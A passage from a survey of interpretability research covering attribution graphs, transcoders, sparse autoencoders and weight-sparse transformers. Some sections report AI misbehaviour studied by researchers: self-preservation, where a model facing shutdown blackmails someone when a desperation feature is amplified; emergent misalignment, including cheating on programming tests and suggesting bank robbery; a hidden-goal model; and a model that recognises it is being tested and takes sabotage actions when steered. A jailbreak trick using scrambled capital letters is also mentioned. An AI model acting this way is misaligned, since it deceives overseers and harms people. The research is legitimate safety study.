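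The two designs can also lead researchers to opposite conclusions. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT License, a standard software licence, and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph had one group of features for forms of the word "sell" and another for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with a memorised correction. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT graph had no equivalent of the verb features, which suggests pure memorisation.

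The interventions show that the verb features affect the real model, so the CLT graph left out something relevant, but this doesn't establish that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. The team accepts that Gemma may use a shallow lookup here and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. It suggested changing the penalty to add up the decoder lengths separately, so that four decoders would be penalized as much as four features. A reader who had tried this on Qwen3 models reported little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

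### Mechanisms that the model does not have

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal Anthropic note, describes transcoders trained on a layer that calculates the absolute value of each number in its input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Transcoders trained on varied data learned these two parts for each number. When one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that fired on this input and produced the whole answer for it.

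The original layer treats that input like any other. The transcoder memorised it because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. The amount of memorisation depended on how often the input was repeated, multiplied by the strength of that penalty. Text from the internet contains many repeated passages, so a transcoder trained on it could plausibly do the same. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the language model had memorised the passage.

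Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value layer, each output depends only on its own input, whereas in a transcoder with the memorising feature, each of the first three outputs depends on all three inputs. Penalising differences between the two Jacobians removed the memorising feature in the toy model but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a transcoder should not copy.

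A more radical change replaces the features themselves. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), argue that transcoders break a computation into too many small pieces, such as the separate entries for pairs of digits in Haiku's addition. Their alternative, abbreviated MOLT, estimates the output of an MLP as

ŷ = Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × Uₜ Vₜ x, summed over all transforms t

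The first factor determines whether transform t is active, where φ is a simple nonlinear function such as a ReLU. The second factor multiplies the input by a matrix. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction and varies only in strength, whereas a transform can write in different directions for different inputs, so one transform could replace many related features.

The team tested MOLTs on the middle layer of Haiku. The smallest MOLTs gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In 18L, the MOLTs' Jacobians also matched the original layer's more closely than the transcoders' did. The match got worse as transcoders grew but stayed more stable for MOLTs. These differences are large, but they concern individual layers, and the team called the work preliminary. Some transforms in the first graphs were easy to interpret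 and others were not. For example, a "France" feature fed a "Paris" feature through a transform that also seemed to mean "France".

### Why the model attended where it did

The original attribution graphs also didn't show why a model attends to a particular earlier word, because they froze its attention patterns. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced this to the earlier word "Sally", which is true but explains little. Researchers already knew that models have induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, but the graph did not show how the model found the earlier "Aunt".

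The same thing happened when Haiku was asked to choose the year in which World War II ended from three options. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues said they had found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

In July 2025 the same group at Anthropic published a repair. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that an attention head gives to an earlier position before it compares positions with each other. If x is the residual stream at the current position (the query) and z is the stream at the earlier one (the key), the score is

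score = x · Wz

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. Writing each stream as a sum of features, with strengths aᵢ and bⱼ and directions dᵢ and dⱼ, turns the score into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢ · Wdⱼ) + terms for constant offsets and reconstruction errors

In this method, called query-key attribution, each term shows how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position together raised or lowered the score.

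Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge in a graph. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With 16 heads per layer and five layers in between, information can pass through one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed SAE features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge covers only one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. However, this makes steps through the MLPs nonlinear again, a problem transcoders had solved, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

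The new method gives a fuller explanation of the Aunt Sally prompt. At the word "Sally", heads that match first names with preceding titles copy information from "Aunt", which produces a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it is a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the attention scores of the most important heads, between 3% and 10% of all heads, and left the other information in "Sally" unchanged. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

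In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended more to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context involved choosing between options. Moving these features from B to another option changed Haiku's answer. The graph still did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 equals 23, again without any clear sign that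 Haiku had worked out the sum first.

Query-key attribution explains a position's attention score but not how other positions' scores affect its attention weight. Suppose two positions have scores of 3 and 1, which give them attention weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score rises to 3, the first position's weight falls to 0.5 although its own score has not changed. The terms that make up the second position's score are available, but a researcher has to search for the relevant ones by hand.

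### Errors, inactive features and features that are too specific

Error nodes can hide nearly all of a model's computation on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, writing the request with scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. This matters for safety work because people who try to get past a model's refusals often write strangely on purpose.

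A graph also includes only active features, although an inactive one can be decisive. For example, if Haiku invents an answer because other features suppress its "can't answer" features, the suppressed features do not appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing the Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin prompts and focusing on features active on at least one of the two. Such a comparison requires a guess about what is missing, whereas one attraction of the graphs was that researchers could explore them without a hypothesis.

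Features can also be narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. A "say during" group in one graph may therefore share few features with the "say during" group in another, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism recurs across prompts.

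Labels can be wrong even for simple features. When the researchers relied on example texts alone, they mislabeled the feature for adding the digits 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could run all 10,000 sums and see exactly where the feature fired. No such complete check exists for features connected with refusals or harm.

### Interference between weights

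These problems all concern graphs of single prompts. The main obstacle to a single map that holds for every prompt is interference, the virtual weights between features that never work together. In 18L, a significant proportion of even the extremely large positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say they study attribution graphs primarily to avoid this problem.

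*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), published in Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, examines the problem in a trained one-layer transformer. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They then asked how much each weight changes the model's predictions, and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss.

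The largest weight from the token "IN" directly to the outputs promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, and its effect on predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effect instead of size put sensible continuations in capital letters at the top. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights were already helpful. So a weight's size is an unreliable guide to its effect on predictions.

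Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. But the helpful virtual weights still outnumber the model's parameters, so filtering out interference is not enough to produce a diagram a person could read. The researchers think a better set of features would help more than a better filter.

Another approach is to train for few connections from the start. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes CLTs in which two features are either connected or not, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off afterwards. Virtual weights may also have a more modest use, as a preliminary Anthropic note from May 2026 reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

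### Open tools and other models

Outside Anthropic, most of this work depends on open models and open transcoders. The *circuit-tracer* library, released in May 2025, made the original kind of graph available for them. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint overview of circuit-tracing research and its open questions. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the overview along with open CLTs, code for training them and a new version of *circuit-tracer*. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training larger CLTs and building graphs from them.

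The method has since spread to models that process images as well as text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B with per-layer transcoders, and people still derive the final circuit from each graph by hand. The paper defines a graph as including tokens, features and outputs but no error nodes, so the graph doesn't show how much the transcoders failed to capture.

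Grouping features by hand has been a weak point since the first graphs, because a researcher who expects a mechanism can choose groups that fit it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically and adds a control that the original case studies lacked. For each group it tests, it also intervenes on a random set of features from outside all the groups, with as many features in each layer as the group has. If the random set changes the output just as much, the intervention is not evidence for the group's label.

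## March 2025 to 2026: where sparse autoencoders stayed in use

By March 2025, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had performed worse than linear probes, prompting and finetuning in most comparisons. Researchers still used them, mostly for questions where nobody could name the relevant concept in advance. It is less clear whether those questions required SAEs, because few of the studies compared them with a simpler method.

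### Looking for a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace a model with a hidden goal. The same model was also used in an auditing game, in which researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the game as a test of whether people can understand what is happening inside a model. Such tests are rare in interpretability because the organisers must already know the answer.

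According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, some of the teams used SAEs to identify the model's problematic behaviour and trace it to the training data. So an SAE can lead investigators to a behaviour that nobody has described to them. This is weaker evidence that they needed an SAE, because the training documents described the goal explicitly and anyone able to search them might have found it by reading. An SAE might be more useful for finding a goal that a model picked up by accident, which its training data would probably not spell out, but this game could not show that.

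### Why narrow bad training spreads

Finetuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

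To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They used text from the model's original training because they assumed the relevant concepts had formed during that training. They then ran the model before and after finetuning on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

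The strongest of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, fired on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Many of the other nine were related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. This suggested that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. On this account, finetuning on bad answers strengthens those characters because imitating them makes the bad answers more likely, and the model takes on the rest of their behaviour too.

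The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is less surprising because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine misaligned models from the same experiments. More usefully, the feature also rose in models that scored zero on the misalignment test. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already clearly more active at 5%. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which was more deceptive on other tests.

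Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions, but they give no measured comparison. They also describe concurrent work in which Soligo and colleagues took the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. The resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models more aligned. Controlling misalignment therefore does not require an SAE. Repairing it does not require one either, since 35 steps of finetuning on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%.

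The SAE added a breakdown of the change into parts that people could name, which gave the researchers the idea of personas. Even this idea had some support from outside the SAE, because reasoning models trained to give bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

The researchers describe their case as fairly easy because they already knew about the bad behaviour, could elicit it readily and were comparing two versions of a model separated by a short finetuning run. They also ranked features using the finetuning data alone, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone who did not know what to look for would have had to pick them out by reading the descriptions.

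Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the finding beyond GPT-4o in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which used SAEs to compare four open models before and after similar finetuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and features related to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The team then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

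### Finding concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tried to explain why SAEs kept failing in some studies and succeeding in others. They argue that the failures came in probing, steering and unlearning, where the researcher names a concept and then acts on it, while the successful studies used SAEs to find the concept. The concept need not be new to science. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

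They think SAEs do worse at detecting and steering known concepts for two simple reasons. SAEs lose some information, so a probe on their features starts at a disadvantage. Prompting works well for steering because developers have already trained models to follow instructions. But probes and prompts need to be given a concept, and neither produces a list of candidates.

Their best evidence comes from a study led by Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper. The study looked for concepts that predict a measured outcome, such as how many people engage with a headline. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. They compared the resulting hypotheses with those from the same procedure without the SAE, from prompting a language model, from topic models and from counts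 of short phrases. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. This comparison supports using SAEs to discover patterns in text, but it doesn't test whether they help explain the inner workings of a model.

The four groups' negative results from late 2024 and early 2025 fit the distinction well, because the researchers had chosen every concept in advance. Smith and colleagues found one good use for their SAEs, which was discovering flaws in their data. Kantamneni and colleagues could also make that kind of discovery with logistic regression, but only after they had learned from the SAE that there was something to find.

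Poor feature descriptions are another difficulty. In AxBench, the published descriptions often pointed to the wrong feature. Bad descriptions should do more harm when researchers use SAEs to make discoveries, because the description is then the result. Peng and colleagues answer that once a concept has a name, a researcher can check it without the SAE by labelling texts for it directly. This catches false leads, but it does not help with concepts that the SAE has missed or absorbed into other features, which are the ones an auditor looking for signs of deception most needs to worry about.

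Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. They also do not rule out that SAEs will become competitive at acting on known concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view from its own work. Its leader, Nanda, said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations but performed worse than steering vectors and linear probes once a researcher roughly knew the concept.

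### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 know it was being tested?

Auditors of a new model do both kinds of task, since they have to find a problem and then measure it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. Sonnet 4.5 had done unusually well on tests of misaligned behaviour, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. The auditors wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without writing so, and whether recognising them made it behave better.

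The auditors trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved partway through its later training, and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On the misalignment tests, the ten features whose activation rose most included several for fake or fictional content. One fired on fabricated claims and made the model more likely to output words such as "fake" and "suspicious". Others fired on machine-generated text and on discussions of AI safety. On one set of invented scenarios, the auditors measured activation only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise there.

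A second comparison used no SAE. It changed the model's logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

amplified logits = final logits + α × (final logits − earlier logits)

The earlier logits come from an older version of Sonnet 4.5 or from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Setting α to 0 gives the final model, −1 gives the earlier one, and 1 exaggerates their differences. The exaggerated model more often mentioned being tested, and often did so sooner. This method therefore also showed that recognition of tests had grown, though the SAE showed the change in the model's internal activity on the prompts alone.

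The auditors measured how the model's behaviour changed when they steered it away from 14 directions. Ten were SAE features: the four that had drawn attention in the comparison and six found in other ways. The other four were steering vectors computed from pairs of contrasting prompts. One of these was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario."

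| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the invented scenarios, steering with any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but only some directions led to misaligned actions. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase. Claude Sonnet 4 had taken misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the research-sabotage ones, and Sonnet 4.5 stayed below both figures even when steered. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part, but not all, of the model's improvement on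 some tests.

Google DeepMind's pragmatic-vision post gives a more dramatic account, in which the tests measured awareness of evaluation instead of alignment and the model deliberately behaved well to pass. Anthropic's results do not support such a strong reading. The auditors found no evidence of an intent to deceive, and thought that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also stressed that the results did not suggest the model was secretly misaligned.

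The Google DeepMind team had a stronger case when it pointed out that the best method was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, despite the field's years of work on SAEs. However, the experiment did not compare the two methods carefully. Anthropic scaled all the SAE directions to the same length but multiplied the contrast vectors by a constant, so those vectors differed in length. The auditors also set the strengths by trial and error. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, one SAE feature ("fake or suspicious content") and one contrast vector (fictional versus real) each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour.

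The simple vectors alone could therefore have produced the headline figure of 8–9%. The idea that the model recognised tests didn't depend on the SAE either, because the model often wrote that it was being tested. The SAE provided the evidence that internal signs of this recognition had grown during training, and it also provided the random directions for the control.

But its features explained little of the model's unsteered behaviour. The auditors took 1,000 responses from the earlier version, excluded those that mentioned testing, and tried to use the four features' activity to tell misaligned responses from aligned ones. They did only slightly better than chance.

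### SAEs in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic kept using SAEs in its audits. In June 2026, it mentioned that its researchers had used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant SAE features for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. This combines the two methods from the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The prompts narrow the search, and the SAE features divide what remains into labeled parts.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the network of Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model. The researchers picked out the features that mattered using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the output. The features' labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To build a probe for any of these, someone would have had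 to think of it first. Continued use shows only that the auditors find SAEs worthwhile, not how much they would miss without them.

### Gemma Scope 2

The Google DeepMind team that had made SAE research a lower priority released the largest new set of open SAEs, Gemma Scope 2. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that fundamental research on such tools was still a low priority for the team, but that it hoped others would find the release useful. The release covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

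McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe several changes that address known faults. They finetuned the SAEs for the chat models on conversations in which Gemma had written the responses, which the original Gemma Scope SAEs had lacked. The team also used a version of Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, and penalised features that fire too often. To control sparsity, it set a target T for the number of active features and penalised the distance from it:

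sparsity loss = λ × (2/T) × (L − T)²

where L is the number of features active on an input. With a target of 50, an input that activates 40 features costs as much as one that activates 60. The usual penalty would always prefer fewer.

The release also includes transcoders for every layer, some with an added matrix that carries the MLP's input directly to its output, so that the features can represent mainly what the MLP does beyond a linear step. CLTs, which take much more compute to train, are available only for the two smallest models. The team recommends the transcoders for attribution graphs and suggests the SAEs for steering, tracing behaviour to features and interpreting directions found by other methods. In the last case, the SAE supplements a simpler method.

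McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a full set of good SAEs takes far more compute to train than probes or steering vectors. Publishing a set lets many people use it without training their own, but each of them still has to find out whether a simpler method would be enough.

### Choosing features and summarising conversations

Two preliminary notes from Anthropic in 2026 deal with practical problems that arise after training. One problem is that features with near-identical descriptions can have different effects. In Anthropic's example from May, several CLT features for "green" were active when Claude answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing another did not change it. The second feature's strongest connections led to features for colour codes used in programming, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question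 asked for the code for green.

The researchers tested whether such connections help identify the feature that matters. They assembled ten groups, each with three to five similar features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group using different information. A score of 0 means Claude always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

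| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it fires most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Here the researchers did test a simpler baseline, the standard descriptions, which barely beat guessing. Using the connections helped, but the best score was still poor, and the test covered only ten groups. With five candidates, one could also easily steer with each and see what happens, so the method would save work mainly when there are many candidates.

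Anthropic applied the same idea to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material with which to blackmail the person responsible. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only amplifying that feature led the model to blackmail. Anthropic did not compare this feature with a steering vector made from contrasting prompts, the method that had worked so well on Sonnet 4.5.

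An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a separate set of active features for every token. If 50 features are active at a time, an auditor has 25,000 activations to read for a 500-token answer, many of them about syntax or particular words. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. With 50 features active per turn, the auditor would have only 50 activations to read for the same answer.

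They tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open chat model. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, but the new one's strongest feature was related to wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of SAE on a larger set of turns. It rated the averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. For picking out the right turn from ten, the averaged features scored 74% and ordinary features scored 95%, because ordinary features often record specific words. The comparison was only between SAEs, so it does not show whether an auditor would learn more from either kind than from asking a language model to read the conversation.

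## November 2025: OpenAI trains models whose weights are mostly zero

Attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders start from a trained model in which concepts and connections overlap. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this overlap by training small language models from scratch with nearly all of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a researcher can follow directly without training a second network to stand in for part of the model.

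### Training with few weights

The models are transformers trained on Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. In an ordinary (dense) model of that width, every MLP neuron takes input from all 2,048 channels. If only one weight in 200 is nonzero, a neuron takes input from about ten. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The model is trained on the usual next-token loss, but after each update the training program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The program keeps all the weights at first, then gradually reduces the number over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if its next update makes it larger in absolute value than one of the kept weights. Because each neuron has so few connections, the model has little room to spread a concept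 over many channels, as it would in superposition.

The models also limit activations, though less strictly, keeping roughly the largest quarter at each point where a component reads or writes. A table of which token tends to follow which is left dense so that the few nonzero weights elsewhere don't have to store common pairs.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each one, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform the task. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

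There are far too many subsets of nodes to try them all, so the program learns a number τᵢ between −1 and 1 for each node i. If τᵢ is above zero, the node stays in the circuit. Otherwise, the program freezes the node at its average activation over the training data, a procedure known as mean ablation. Pruning minimises

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where the constant k is the price of a node. A choice between keeping and freezing has no useful gradient, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The researchers then adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or 86%, for the right continuation.

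A circuit that reaches this target is sufficient for the task, at least when the rest of the model is frozen at its average activations. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, the researchers ablate only the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, and performance on the task collapses.

Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values the node takes on other text, and also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

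### Closing a quotation

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It depends on two neurons in the first MLP layer, which read the embedding of the opening mark. One is a detector, positive for both single and double marks, and the other is a classifier, positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

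An attention head in layer 10 takes its key from the detector and its value from the classifier. The key determines where the head attends, and the value is the information it carries over. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, where the key is high.

As an invented example, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. Suppose also that the value is +2 for a double opening mark, −2 for a single one, and 0 for the other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. The head outputs about +1.9 or −1.9, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

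To test whether the query is constant, the researchers held it fixed across ordinary code. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The researchers thought this was few enough that someone could have found the circuit without starting from the task.

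A second circuit, which counts brackets, led to a testable prediction. The model has to close a list with one bracket or a nested list with two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. In a text of ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would tell them apart. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one and close it with one bracket.

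Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also fooled the sparse model, as the circuit implied. These results support the explanation better than a low task loss does, because the researchers used it to predict errors on inputs they hadn't used to find it.

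The bracket circuit is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They chose this circuit, the quotation circuit and a third one because all three looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### Size, scale and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss on ordinary code. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges.

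Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions, because each neuron then has fewer connections and training has more choice about where to put them. But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

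Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Most of an AI chip's speed comes from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in those units and about 60 trillion outside them. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think some of it will remain, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

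Leo Gao, who led the work and favours ambitious interpretability, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that he accepts the downside of training a new model in exchange for clean circuits. When Gao announced the paper in a forum post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could extend to things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper tentatively suggests that complex behaviour would produce enormous circuits that people might need AI systems to read, and that some complex behaviour may have no simple description.

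### Bridges to an existing model

Since nobody will replace a frontier model with a sparse one, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense model that already exists. They train the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder f, which converts the dense model's activations h into the sparse model's activations s, and a decoder g, which converts them back. One part of the training loss measures the conversion errors:

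bridge loss = Σ [error of fᵢ(hᵢ) against sᵢ + error of gᵢ(sᵢ) against hᵢ], summed over bridges

Even if the conversion is accurate, the two models could process the activations differently. Two more loss terms therefore use mixed runs, in which the early layers come from one model and the later layers from the other, and push the output of each run towards that of the dense model. With L places to switch, there are about 2^L possible mixtures, so the team trains only on those that switch once.

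The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the quotation task, they changed one channel of the sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark to its value for a single one, and used a bridge to convert the change into a direction for the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. In the other test, a channel tracked whether a line began with a word such as "while", which calls for a colon at the end of the line. Changing that channel made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

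The tests show that a readable channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that controls the same choice in the dense one, but they do not establish that the dense model uses the same circuit to make that choice. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. For large models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception or refusal.

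### Compared with attribution graphs

Sparse circuits avoid several of the problems with attribution graphs. They contain no error nodes, they show why an attention head attends where it does, and one circuit covers every prompt in a task. Forcing most weights to zero also removes most of the interference that makes a global map of a dense model unreadable. However, the circuits explain how a small model closes quotation marks, while attribution graphs partially explained how a commercial model plans rhymes and recalls state capitals.

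The small models would be more useful if large ones contained similar circuits. As preliminary evidence that they do, Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models could predict the same tokens poorly while using different circuits. The 2026 study of interference weights in Transformer Circuits Thread describes a possible way to recover a sparse model from a dense one, by identifying and removing the dense model's interference weights.

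### Can pruning invent a circuit?

In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, argued in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that the pruning step can produce circuits that the model does not use. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and largely reproduced OpenAI's main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits. On one of three tasks, however, the difference in size was smaller, and one of the three sparse models showed no advantage.

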